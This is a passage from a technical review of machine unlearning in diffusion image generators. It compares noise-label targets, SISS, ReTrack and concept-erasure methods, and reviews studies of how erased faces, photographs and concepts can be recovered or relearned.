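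*Designing to Forget* comes closest to an outside test of noise labels. It ran the released code for EraseDiff, which has a version with uniform noise labels, and could not fully reproduce the published results. The model mostly kept the classes it was supposed to forget, with unlearning accuracy ranging from 27.6% for cats to 71.9% for automobiles. FID on the retained classes was between 8.4 and 8.9, better than after retraining. The paper doesn't specify whether it ran the noise version, so this is at best a hint that noise labels need careful tuning.

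All of these tests of noise used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels and at most ten classes. Neither Heng and Soh nor Spartalis and colleagues tested noise on Stable Diffusion.

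## Can noise remove individual training images without harm?

Selective Amnesia and SAFEMax attach their noise to a class label, so the network can use the label to determine when to produce the altered output. Many deletion requests concern one photograph in a model that takes no labels, such as a generator trained on a collection of faces. Alberti and colleagues point out that Selective Amnesia and SalUn can't be used there, because both need a class or prompt to redirect. A noise target can be used, because its loss needs only the picture to be forgotten, but the network then has to recognise that picture from the noisy mixture x_t alone.

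A prompt doesn't always single out the image to be removed. When Stable Diffusion has memorised a photograph, its caption may produce the photograph in some samples and harmless pictures in others. Training the model to output noise for that caption would remove the harmless pictures as well as the photograph.

### Two targets for nearly the same input

The forgotten picture is harder for a network to recognise at later diffusion steps. Suppose two 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures typically differ by 0.5 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1. At step 500 of the usual schedule, the centres of their noisy versions are 8.1 noise standard deviations apart, so an ideal observer could almost always tell which picture was underneath. At step 900 the distance is 0.46, and the observer would be right only 59% of the time. A real network will probably do worse.

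For a noisy retained picture, the correct answer is the noise in the mixture. For a forgotten one, it is the unrelated noise n, and the best guess is the average of n, μ. If the network can't tell which kind of picture it has received, it has to compromise. Write p_r and p_f for the probability densities of noisy retained and noisy forgotten pictures, and λ for the weight of the forgetting loss. The best response is

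(p_r(x_t) E_r[ε | x_t] + λ p_f(x_t) μ) / (p_r(x_t) + λ p_f(x_t))

where E_r is the average over the retain set. At the clean end, p_f is far larger than p_r close to the forgotten picture and negligible elsewhere, so the network can answer μ there and leave everything else alone. At the noisy end the two densities are nearly equal, and the best response for every picture becomes

(E_r[ε | x_t] + λμ) / (1 + λ)

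Every new sample starts at the noisy end, so this affects everything the model generates. The size of the forget set doesn't appear in the formula because each loss is an average over its own set, so one photograph among 30,000 can distort these predictions as much as a whole class. With λ = 1 and labels that average 0, the prediction halves, which is roughly where runaway noise starts in the simplified model of partial training.

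Labels with a nonzero average cause another problem because they shift every predicted value in the same direction. With uniform labels on [0, 1] and λ = 0.1, the network keeps 91% of its normal prediction and adds about 0.045 to every value. If this happened over the noisiest 100 steps, the standard sampler would darken the whole mixture by about 0.06. In a small picture with 3,072 values, the average of pure noise normally varies by only 0.018, about a third of that shift.

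### How EraseDiff handles the conflict

Wu and colleagues designed EraseDiff to reconcile the two losses through the update rule. They write L_r for the ordinary loss on the retain set and L_f for the forgetting loss, and pose the problem as

minimise L_r(θ), subject to L_f(θ) − min_φ L_f(φ) ≤ 0

The constraint requires the forgetting loss to be already as low as it can go. Since nobody knows the true minimum, the algorithm copies the current weights, runs K steps of gradient descent on L_f alone, and uses the result as an estimate. Call the left side of the constraint g. The algorithm then looks for the update closest to ∇L_r that still lowers g at a required rate a_t:

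update = ∇L_r + λ_t ∇g, where λ_t = max((a_t − ∇g·∇L_r) / ‖∇g‖², 0)

Feng and colleagues use the same formula to control how much an image-completion model forgets. Wu and colleagues set the required rate to a fixed multiple of ‖∇g‖².

The formula guarantees a fall only in the forgetting loss, although Shi and colleagues describe the method as ensuring that both losses fall. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the update reduces to a multiple of ∇g, and L_r rises. No weighting of gradients can make a network give two different outputs for the same input, so the rule can't help at the noisiest steps, where the inputs from forgotten and retained pictures overlap. It can help where the network could separate the two sets of pictures but has not yet learned to.

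To check whether the conflict was real, Wu and colleagues erased airplanes from a CIFAR-10 model and measured the cosine similarity between each update and the two gradients. A negative value means the update works against that gradient's goal. With a plain weighted sum of the losses, one similarity tended to be negative whenever the other was positive, and they kept swapping signs. With EraseDiff, both were mostly positive. This is good evidence of conflict, although it covers only one class in a model that receives labels, where the conflict should be milder.

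### Which target does EraseDiff use?

Descriptions of EraseDiff disagree about its target because the target changed between versions. The earlier version, *EraseDiff* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024), trains the network to predict uniform noise on the images to be forgotten. The version published at CVPR in 2025 mainly uses the model's prediction for another class as the target and keeps noise as a variant. Alberti and colleagues cite the earlier version and write the loss with uniform noise, and Shi and colleagues follow them. An unconditional model has no other class whose prediction could serve as the target, so their tests on single images evaluate noise as label.

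When the network had a class label, noise worked well as a target, but the harm to other classes varied. Wu and colleagues used the earlier version to remove birds and ships from a CIFAR-10 model in about ten minutes, compared with roughly 27 hours for retraining. Their classifier recognised only 26 of 10,000 generated pictures as birds or ships. Average FID for the eight other classes worsened from 15.3 to 26.7, while retraining left it at 15.3. In the later version, they erased airplanes with noise labels, and FID on the retained classes improved from 9.63 to 7.61, compared with 8.66 when the target was another class.

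The newer update rule may explain part of that improvement. The earlier version uses a fixed weight of 0.1 by default, and its detailed algorithm treats the estimated minimum of L_f as a constant. A constant has no gradient, so the method amounts to ordinary training on L_r + 0.1 L_f. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of classes erased.

The earlier version also removes attributes such as blond hair and glasses from face generators that take no labels. Where the original model would have drawn the attribute, the altered one draws either a face without it or something unrecognisable. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only groups of pictures that share significant features, and a single photograph gives the network much less to recognise.

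### What SISS and ReTrack aim at instead

SISS, short for Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores, has no forgetting target. Alberti and colleagues start from ordinary training on the retain set and rewrite its loss as the loss on all the data minus the loss on the forgotten pictures. They then give the subtracted part extra weight, which turns the objective into

L_r − s · k/(n − k) · L_A

where L_A is the ordinary denoising loss on the k forgotten pictures out of n, and s sets the extra weight. This is gradient ascent held in check by training on the retain set. They adjust s so that the gradient of the ascent term is about a tenth as long as the other one, and prove that the retain loss still falls if the steps are small enough. The importance sampling saves computation. Each noisy picture comes from either a forgotten or a retained photograph and serves both terms, so the network runs once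 instead of twice.

ReTrack, by Shi and colleagues, uses a substitute target. It adds noise to the forgotten picture and then trains the network as if the mixture had come from a retained picture a_r, with the target

(x_t − √ᾱ_t a_r) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

ReTrack averages the loss over the ten retained pictures nearest to the forgotten one and gives more weight to those more likely to have produced the mixture. If it used the whole retain set, the output that minimizes the loss would exactly match the prediction of an ideal network trained without the forgotten picture.

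ReTrack's target largely avoids the conflict at the noisy end. So little of either picture is left there that swapping one for another changes the target by less than 2% of the difference between them, while a noise label changes it by roughly the full size of the prediction. At the clean end, ReTrack trains the network to turn the forgotten photograph into particular retained ones, which could make the model more likely to reproduce someone else's photograph. The main results would not show this, because they measure similarity only to the forgotten picture.

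### Results on faces, digits and small pictures

Shi and colleagues ran the same kind of face test that Alberti and colleagues used for gradient ascent, but with ten faces instead of six and 40 training steps instead of 60. Similarity is again the copy-detection score for a reconstruction from step 250.

| Method | Six faces: FID | Six faces: similarity | Ten faces: FID | Ten faces: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
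| Original model | 30.3 | 0.87 | 18.0 | 0.88 |
| Training on retain set only | 19.6 | 0.87 | 22.2 | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent | 334.3 | 0.02 | 424.6 | 0.14 |
| EraseDiff, noise labels | 117.8 | 0.19 | 113.2 | 0.33 |
| SISS | 25.1 | 0.36 | 22.0 | 0.50 |
| ReTrack | – | – | 21.3 | 0.41 |

Removing one photograph out of 30,000 with noise labels pushed FID above 110 in both tests. EraseDiff reduced similarity more than SISS or ReTrack, so some of the damage could come from training it for too long. But in the ten-face test, its similarity was only 0.08 below ReTrack's, while its FID was more than five times as high.

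It isn't clear how low the similarity should go. At step 250 the mixture still contains slightly more picture than noise, with coefficients of 0.72 and 0.69, so a model that had never seen the face might restore much of it. Neither group gives a score for such a model, so a very low similarity may indicate local damage rather than successful forgetting.

A simpler test by Alberti and colleagues does include a retrained model. They trained a generator on handwritten digits plus a picture of a T-shirt, which made up 1% of the data and appeared in 0.74% of generated samples. After 300 steps of SISS, the T-shirt appeared in none of 30,720 samples, and the inception score fell only from 9.6 to 9.2. EraseDiff cut the inception score to 5.1 in 100 steps. Both methods made the T-shirt less likely than retraining did, but SISS came closer to the retrained model. The T-shirt's negative log-likelihood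 was 6.17 after retraining, 8.09 after SISS and 12.04 after EraseDiff.

Shi and colleagues stopped after 50 steps on the same task and found noise labels less harmful. EraseDiff produced about two T-shirts in total over ten runs of 50,000 samples each. SISS averaged about 26 per run, but this varied greatly between runs. FID was 1.2 for the original model, 6.9 for EraseDiff and 3.1 for SISS, although EraseDiff's score also varied widely. ReTrack did best, with no T-shirts and an FID of 2.1. The T-shirt may be an easy case for noise labels because it covers much more of the picture than a digit, so the network can probably recognise it through heavy noise.

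Individual CIFAR-10 images were harder to remove. EraseDiff, which uses noise labels, lowered similarity only from 0.54 to 0.48 and raised FID from 5.3 to 29.2. SISS lowered similarity to 0.45 with an FID of 9.1, and ReTrack lowered it to 0.37 with an FID of 8.5. Noise labels did worse on both forgetting and image quality, so they would not be the better choice however the two were weighted.

### Memorised photographs in Stable Diffusion

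Alberti and colleagues also collected 45 captions that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training photograph. Each caption has only one matching photograph, so they had no natural retain set. Many captions produced only copies, so the researchers edited the wording until some variety appeared. Adding two apostrophes was enough for "Mothers influence on her young hippo". They then generated 128 pictures per caption and automatically separated the copies from the rest. Holding the caption constant let them treat the model as unconditional.

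A run counted as successful if none of 16 final samples copied the photograph and the average score on CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality, stayed at or above 0.35 throughout. SISS stopped the copying for almost 90% of the captions. EraseDiff harmed quality moderately and succeeded noticeably less often, and its successes didn't carry over well from the edited captions to the originals. Some of its failures may be runs that stopped the copying but fell below the quality threshold. Sixteen samples are also too few to rule out occasional copying.

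In a similar test on 48 captions, Shi and colleagues found that ReTrack reduced similarity to the photograph almost as much as gradient ascent did, without the severe loss of quality. The harm from EraseDiff seems smaller in Stable Diffusion than in the face generator. One reason may be that the network receives the caption, which limits the confusion to pictures with the same caption.

### Forgetting only at some steps and frequencies

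*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* limits forgetting to certain sampling steps to try to reduce the damage. The noisiest steps determine the broad content of an image, the middle steps determine which particular image it becomes, and the last steps refine the detail. For a model without labels, the method therefore applies the forgetting loss only between steps 250 and 750. For memorised captions in Stable Diffusion, it uses steps 750 to 1,000, where the caption has the most influence.

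These choices fit the analysis of the conflict. When there is no label, the method avoids the steps at which forgotten and retained pictures look alike. A caption gives the network another way to distinguish the pictures, so it can learn to respond differently even at those steps.

Before computing the forgetting loss, the method also uses a Fourier transform to split the difference between prediction and target into slowly and rapidly varying patterns, and discards the rapid ones. Training then changes the broad shapes in the forgotten picture and mostly preserves its fine texture.

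This preserves image quality but doesn't save computation. On the six faces used by Alberti and colleagues, adding both restrictions to SISS barely changed the similarity at step 250 (from 0.336 to 0.345) and raised an automatic aesthetic score from 4.09 to 5.52. The score for the five retained faces most like each forgotten one also rose slightly, from 6.24 to 6.45. FID stayed between 23 and 24. The filter makes each pass through the data about 6% slower, though forgetting on Stable Diffusion took fewer passes.

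The paper includes a proof that the method improves the trade-off between forgetting and preservation. The proof assumes that selective training changes the chosen steps more and the others less, which is most of what it is meant to show. The paper's measurements only partly support this assumption. After training on the middle steps, the squared change at the noisiest steps was still 0.70, on a scale where the change at directly targeted steps is 1.

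The experiments apply these restrictions to SISS, gradient ascent and two methods based on preference training, but not to EraseDiff. Noise labels might benefit more from them than the other methods would, because leaving out the noisiest steps would remove the part of the loss that should do the most harm. However, the middle steps would still affect the rest of the network through the shared weights.

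The paper also argues that EraseDiff's low similarity scores mostly reflect ruined pictures. To correct for this, it scales the difference between the reconstruction and the photograph to a fixed strength, adds it back to the photograph and measures similarity again. On this measure, where lower is better, EraseDiff scores 0.551, SISS 0.430 and selective SISS 0.349. However, a face is still easy to recognise under moderate noise, so the corrected measure penalises noise by design.

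### Can an outsider tell what the model forgot?

A model retrained without a photograph handles it like any other picture outside its training data. It generates an ordinary image that fits the caption, and it restores an ordinary face from a half-noised copy. If an unlearned model returns noise for this photograph and clean pictures for others, anyone who has the photograph can infer that it was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed.

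Researchers who study unlearning in classifiers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house drew attention to it. A classifier trained to give random answers on forgotten examples may be more uncertain about them than about examples it has never seen. In an image generator, evidence of forgetting can be visible in the output. An outsider still needs the photograph or its caption to check for it, because ordinary samples from a face generator will rarely show one particular person.

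*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* tested how visible the damage is. Three language models received normal reference images and scored unlearned outputs from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 1 (realistic).

| Method | Score from ChatGPT-5 | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| SISS with selected steps and frequencies | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

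All three judges found most of the SISS outputs abnormal, even though SISS barely affects the model's overall FID. The selective version's outputs looked much more natural. The comparison has no scores for the original model's reconstructions, so it's unclear how often the judges would call a normal output abnormal. It also omits EraseDiff, whose outputs would probably look at least as abnormal, since its aesthetic score on the same faces was 3.70, compared with 4.09 for SISS.

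An attacker who can measure the model's prediction error could pick out forgotten pictures even when they look ordinary. The same paper ran two membership inference attacks, which use this error to guess whether a picture was in the training data. In one, pictures the model had never seen had 1.32 times the error of training pictures. Pictures forgotten with SISS had 108 times the error, and the selective version reduced this to 5.8 times. In the other, the ratios were 1.12 for unseen pictures, 278 for SISS and 53 for the selective version.

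Matching the noise's mean and covariance to those of the forgotten photographs would not hide the deletion, although Li and colleagues proposed it to protect privacy. Two sets of images can share those statistics and look nothing alike. Anyone who submits a cropped photograph and gets back a square of static can see that the model handles it differently. The leak is less personal in their experiments because the model forgets whole classes. New photographs from those classes also come back as static, so the output reveals which class was removed but not which photographs were in the training set.

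A realistic substitute should reveal less, though it may not hide the deletion completely. In the ten-face test by Shi and colleagues, the average negative log-likelihood of the forgotten photographs was 1.29 under the original model, 1.51 after ReTrack and 2.59 after EraseDiff. The comparison needs a score for faces the model never saw, because a perfect deletion would match that score rather than the original 1.29. On the T-shirt, ReTrack reached 8.28, well above the 6.17 that Alberti and colleagues measured after retraining.

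## Can the erased content still be recovered?

A model that returns static for a forgotten class no longer draws that class on request, but its weights may still contain everything needed to draw it, and we can't tell from the static alone whether they do. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unstable Unlearning* that a model that produced only random noise would pass any test of forgetting.

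*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways erasure can work. In avoidance, the model keeps its knowledge of a concept but steers away from it when prompted for it. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input. The paper also notes that a diffusion model usually produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. Producing noise for "airplane" is therefore a learned response to that label, which fits avoidance at least as well as removal.

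### What each placement leaves untouched

A forgetting loss trains the model only on certain inputs, so the old behaviour can survive on others. The gaps described here are deductions from the losses, except where a test is mentioned.

When noise replaces the training images for the forgotten label, the network receives only static mixed with more noise under that label during unlearning. Halfway through the diffusion process, a partly noised photograph of an airplane is still easy to distinguish from partly noised static, and the network hasn't been trained to respond differently to it. The network may have learned to ignore surrounding pixels whenever the label is "airplane", or it may restore the airplane as before. Heng and Soh's forgetting scores can't distinguish these outcomes, because they are based on pictures generated from scratch. Their weight penalty may even help preserve the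 network's ability to draw airplanes, because it uses Fisher information averaged over all the original classes and so also protects weights that matter for airplanes.

Noise as label closes this gap, because training uses real forgotten pictures with noise added. But the loss applies only under the forgotten label. The easiest solution may be for the network to output a constant when it receives "airplane" and otherwise work as before. The forgetting loss never covers a partly noised airplane with the label "bird" or with no label. In a text-to-image model, the loss would miss more cases, since people can describe an object without naming it.

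A model without labels can't use such a switch. It has to recognise the forgotten photograph, so its weights must still hold some information about that photograph.

Li and colleagues' method, which feeds noise to the frozen model, changes only the encoder, so the decoder can still draw the forgotten classes if it receives a suitable vector. The encoder may also keep more than its usual outputs suggest. When Xuan and Li altered the inputs to a masked autoencoder unlearned in this way, it again completed forgotten photographs well. Since the decoder depends on the encoder for information about the photograph, the encoder must still have been able to extract it. This is direct evidence that a noise target can hide content without removing it. Li and colleagues' cross-check used ordinary inputs, so it could not have revealed the problem. Feng and colleagues' version trains the decoder too, so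 the argument about the decoder doesn't apply to it.

Other recovery studies provide only indirect evidence, because none of them describes a method with a noise target. Two of them tested EraseDiff, which used noise labels in its earlier version and another class's prediction in its later one, but it isn't clear which target the tested models had.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

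The closest available test of starting from a partly noised image has the original model begin a picture and the erased model finish it. Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Stable Diffusion in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, using several erasure methods, including Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Kumari and colleagues' method. In one example, a model with nudity supposedly erased produced it again after the original model had done about 9% of the denoising steps. In another, Van Gogh's style returned after 25%. The researchers concluded that the methods break the link between a prompt and a concept but leave the concept in the model.

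The examples are more informative than the scores. One score is meant to rise as a picture more closely resembles the original model's work, but its formula makes it fall. The original model also supplies part of the content, and it may have determined much of the layout after a quarter of the steps.

Lu and colleagues ran a broader comparison of seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. The methods include gradient ascent and two versions of ESD. Task Vector fine-tunes the model towards the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way. UCE and RECE calculate changes to the weights that link text to images, and STEREO trains against prompts that still bring the concept back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested concept, in per cent. The original model scored 78% on the erased concepts.

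| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text input | Original model did 5 of 50 steps | Original model did 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise during sampling | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| ESD, all weights | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
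| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD, text-related weights | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts, with scores below 5%. Their scores differ widely on the other tests. When the original model runs only the first five steps, UCE's score rises to 42.7%, while gradient ascent's stays near 1%.

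The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised only 52.2% of unrelated concepts, compared with 75.0% after UCE. A model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse, so some of the resistance may come from general damage. The extra-noise test is biased towards recovery, because Lu and colleagues ran it several times per picture and kept the result most similar to the concept.

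A noise target could give a misleading result in the finishing test. Suppose noise labels have driven every prediction for "airplane" to 0, and the original model hands over a half-finished airplane at step t. A deterministic sampler without clipping then returns

x_0 + √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) ε

This is the original model's airplane x_0 with the remaining noise still on it. If the handover comes late enough, a classifier will recognise the airplane even though the erased model has added nothing. A fair test would compare the result with the half-finished picture.

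### Pictures that an erased model can still produce

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues took pictures of erased concepts and searched for a starting noise from which the erased model would reproduce each one. They measured the quality of each reproduction and how typical its starting noise was compared with those for ordinary photographs. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts in Stable Diffusion, though not every method on every concept.

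In every case they tested, the researchers found a starting noise that worked well, and for many methods it was about as typical as with the original model. They measured this by dividing the starting noises' distance from normal draws for the erased pictures by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 indicates no difference, and a high ratio indicates forgetting. The highest was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes. In a smaller sample, they also found at least ten distinct starting noises for each picture, with somewhat lower quality.

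In EraseDiff's results on nudity, the starting noises that led to erased pictures had an average negative log-likelihood of about 24,400, compared with 24,900 for ordinary photographs, so by this measure the erased pictures were slightly easier to reach. But noise drawn by the sampler averages about 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91. The starting noises for the erased pictures are therefore about 12 standard deviations from a typical draw, and a user would almost never get one by chance. The study shows that the model can represent the pictures, but it doesn't measure how often the model would generate them.

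Reproducing a picture is also weak evidence of memory. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church photograph into small patches, shuffled them and repeated the test on a model with churches erased. The model partly reproduced the scrambled picture, though much less accurately than normal ones. When they put the reproduction's patches back in order, its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only about 10% lower than the original photograph's. A model can therefore partly reproduce pictures unlike anything it learned to generate. A model trained without churches would be a useful comparison.

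Noise labels would create an extreme version of this problem. If the model always predicts 0, the deterministic sampler multiplies its starting values by 157 under the usual schedule for small pictures. Starting from any picture divided by 157 would therefore reproduce that picture exactly, even if the weights held no information about it. The likelihood measure should detect this case because the starting values would be far too small for a typical noise sample.

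In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) provide a better control for memorised training photographs. They used 500 captions known to trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion and focused on those that produce near-exact copies. After applying each removal method, they searched for other text embeddings (the numerical form in which the model receives text) that might still trigger the photographs. They limited the search to a tenth of the effort needed to make the model copy an arbitrary picture. With this limit, the search made the original model copy at most 2% of pictures it had not memorised.

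The share of memorised photographs that the model copied in at least one of ten samples was as follows:

| Method | Original caption | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 98% | – |
| NeMo, which switches off selected neurons | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda, which removes selected weights | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | – | 98% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | – | 97% |
| SISS | – | 39% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues' method | – | 2% |

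The first two removal methods mostly stop the model from copying the photographs when given their original captions, but the photographs remain in the model. ESD targets broad concepts, so its poor result on single photographs is less surprising. Kumari and colleagues designed their method to remove memorised images as well, but it did no better. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that both methods fail because they train on a single caption or variants of it. SISS did better but still left more than a third of the photographs recoverable.

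Kowalczuk and colleagues' own method uses substitute targets. It repeatedly finds text inputs that still make the model reproduce a photograph, and trains the model to respond with similar pictures that aren't copies. Image quality improved slightly, with FID falling from 14.44 to 13.61. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the method also trains on many such inputs and updates all the weights. The same training might also work with noise as the target.

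Their results do suggest that noise tied to a single caption would be easy to get around. For one memorised photograph, they started the search from 100 random points, and every search found a text input that reproduced it. These inputs were as widely scattered as the starting points. A model that had learned to return static for the original caption would still have to avoid reproducing the photograph from all these other inputs.

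### Does the result depend on the starting noise?

Some erased concepts return when the same prompt is run from a different random starting noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested nine methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion, none described as using a noise target. The test generated one image for each of 200 prompts from a fixed starting noise, then 20 more per prompt from different starting noises.

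No method's overall failure rate changed by more than about five percentage points. ESD, for example, produced nudity in 14.0% of the single pictures and 12.75% of the larger set. One picture per prompt is therefore enough to estimate the average reasonably well, but it is much less reliable for judging a particular prompt. Among prompts that had passed with the fixed start, nudity returned in 7% of pictures for ESD and 25% for UCE. A prompt that fails 7% of the time has a 93% chance of passing a single test, but a 77% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries.

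The method with the highest return rate, 55%, had hardly worked in the first place, since 76% of its single pictures contained nudity. SalUn had the lowest return rate, 1%, but also the worst image quality and the weakest match between pictures and prompts.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* attributes the problem to short training runs that sample starting noises at random and miss many that still lead to the concept. Its remedy gives more weight to starting noises for which a classifier still detects the concept. For ESD, this reduced failures in the larger set from 510 to 201 out of 4,000.

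In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), from the same group, go further by searching for starts that bring the concept back and then training the model on them. They tested five methods, again none with a noise target, on SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. With 20 starts per prompt, failures fell for all five methods, by between 18% and 90%. With one start per prompt, two methods appeared to get worse, from 13 to 15 failures and from 12 to 14. A difference of two pictures in 200 is well within chance, so this test was too small to detect the improvement.

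Noise targets may make erased content harder to recover. Once fully trained, a model with noise labels gives the same response to every input under the forgotten label, so no ordinary starting noise should produce the forgotten class. When the training image is noise, the training inputs at the noisiest steps look almost exactly like the sampler's starting noise, so training covers the possible starts fairly evenly. These are deductions too, and if training stopped early, some starts could still produce the forgotten class.

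### Relearning after further training

Fine-tuning can also undo erasure unintentionally. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased content from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other subjects of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the models on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often automatic classifiers recognised the erased content before and after fine-tuning. The objects were cars, ships and birds.

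| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

EraseDiff is the clearest warning that erased content can return. Its erasure looked almost perfect before fine-tuning, but for objects it was gone afterwards. If the tested model used noise labels, this result would be direct evidence against them.

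UCE held up best, and it uses a substitute target that maps a celebrity to something like "a person". But the substitute may not be the reason, because UCE also calculates its weight changes directly and changes only the weights that link text to images. UCE was the weakest method in Lu and colleagues' test with optimised text inputs, so a method can resist accidental relearning and still leave the concept easy to recover through a deliberate search.

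Suriyakumar and colleagues explain relearning with a simplified model whose prediction is W x_t, where W is a matrix. They count unlearning as successful when the prediction is zero in the forgotten directions, which is also what noise labels aim for. The gradient of ordinary fine-tuning is

2(W Σ_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) I)

where Σ_t describes how the values in x_t vary together and I is the identity matrix. In the forgotten directions the first term is zero, but the second isn't. Fine-tuning therefore starts to restore noise removal there.

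They argue that this happens whenever the new pictures overlap with the forgotten content. In their model it happens even without any overlap, because the added noise covers every direction. But fully trained weights would depend only on the new pictures and the noise, so the model explains how static could disappear after fine-tuning, not how a particular face returns. For the face to return, the original knowledge must have survived in a form that this simple model can't represent. For example, it could have survived behind a label switch, which fine-tuning could turn off so that the old weights generate the face again.

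In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) propose a method that adds noise to the model's weights rather than using it as a forgetting target. At every step, they shrink the weights slightly and mix in a small amount of fresh random values, while training on the retain set and using gradient ascent on the forget set. Their tests therefore don't measure what happens when a model learns to output static.

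Tran and Woo measure resistance by adding up the excess loss while the model relearns the forgotten data, so a higher total means slower relearning. Their abstract reports strong resistance for both classifiers and image generators. But on Stable Diffusion, every version with weight noise relearned nudity slightly faster than the method it modified, with totals only 1% to 5% lower. They acknowledge this in their results and suggest the optimiser may be responsible. Adding weight noise to ESD still cut its nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, even though the model then relearned nudity slightly faster.

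## Why do text-to-image methods usually choose a substitute over noise?

Heng and Soh used noise for their small models but switched to a substitute for Stable Diffusion. A request to a ten-class generator specifies only a class, such as airplane, so answering with noise removes nothing else the user asked for. A text prompt usually specifies more. If a model answers "Brad Pitt in a tuxedo" with noise, the user loses the tuxedo as well as the actor.

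Selective Amnesia used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 pictures of "a middle aged man", then trained it to produce such pictures for "Brad Pitt". For Angelina Jolie, it used "a middle aged woman". The rest of the method stayed the same. The paper's Corollary 1 favours targets far from the forgotten pictures, so the choice of these substitutes rests on usefulness, not on the theory.

### How well the celebrity substitutes worked

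To test the result, Heng and Soh generated 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts that named the celebrity. A detector looked for faces and estimated the probability that any face it found belonged to the celebrity. They also tested ESD-x, the version of Erased Stable Diffusion that retrains only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the picture, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which leaves the weights unchanged and steers the sampler away from a concept.

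| Method | Pitt: pictures without a face | Pitt: recognition score | Jolie: pictures without a face | Jolie: recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| SLD | 14.1% | 0.005 | 11.9% | 0.033 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |

The substitute kept people in the pictures, but it removed the celebrities less thoroughly than the other two methods. Most faces scored close to zero, but a few scored high. Heng and Soh thought only one of the five highest-scoring pictures for Pitt might pass for him. They also suspected that SLD scored so low partly because its faces were distorted.

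These measures could not have been a fair test of a noise target. An image of pure noise contains no face, so it would count as a failure in the first column and be left out of the average in the second.

The same approach worked less well for nudity, where the substitute was "a person wearing clothes". On a benchmark of 4,703 inappropriate prompts, detections of exposed female breasts fell from 295 to 83, compared with 26 for ESD. Many of the remaining pictures came from prompts that named an artist or style associated with nudity without mentioning it directly. Using noise instead would probably not have prevented these pictures, because the training covered only four words: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual".

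### Why a distant target can harm related concepts

After the model forgot Angelina Jolie, its pictures of Jennifer Aniston also changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly changed. Heng and Soh call this "concept leakage" and suspect that the model associates Aniston with Jolie more closely than it does the other two. Retraining only the cross-attention layers avoided the change.

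Leakage can also help by extending the substitution to prompts that don't name the person. A prompt for the film *Maleficent*, in which Jolie plays the title role, produced the substitute. Retraining only the cross-attention layers made the model worse at handling such indirect prompts. The evidence for both effects is a handful of sample pictures, with no noise target for comparison.

A single linear layer shows why the distance to the target might matter. Suppose the layer multiplies a prompt's vector e_u by a weight matrix, and its output for that prompt has to move by Δ. The smallest sufficient change to the weights is Δe_uᵀ/‖e_u‖². The output for a related prompt e_n then moves by

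Δ (e_u · e_n) / ‖e_u‖²

If the two vectors have the same length, this is Δ times their cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.8, the related concept moves 80% as far as the forgotten one, so doubling the distance to the target doubles the damage to the related concept. Training on retained concepts can undo some of this damage, but only for the concepts it includes.

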